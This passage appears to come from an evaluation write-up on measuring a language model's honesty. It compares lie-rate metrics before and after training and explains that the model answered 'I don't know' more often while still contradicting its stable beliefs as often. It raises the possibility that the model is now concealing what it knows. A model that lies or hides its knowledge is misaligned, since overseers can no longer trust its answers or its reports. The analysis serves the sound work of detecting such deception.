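| 1 − P(lie) | 68% | 80% |
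| Honest, as a share of all propositions | 32% | 20% |
| Lied, as a share of stable beliefs | 40% | 40% |

The training made the model answer "I don't know" to more of the neutral questions. This left it with fewer recorded beliefs to contradict, but it contradicted the remaining ones as often as before. It therefore became neither more honest, as the first percentage suggests, nor less honest, as the second suggests. The developer should judge the fix by the last row, and should also check the propositions on which the model lost its stable belief. If it used to answer those correctly and consistently, it may now be concealing what it knows.
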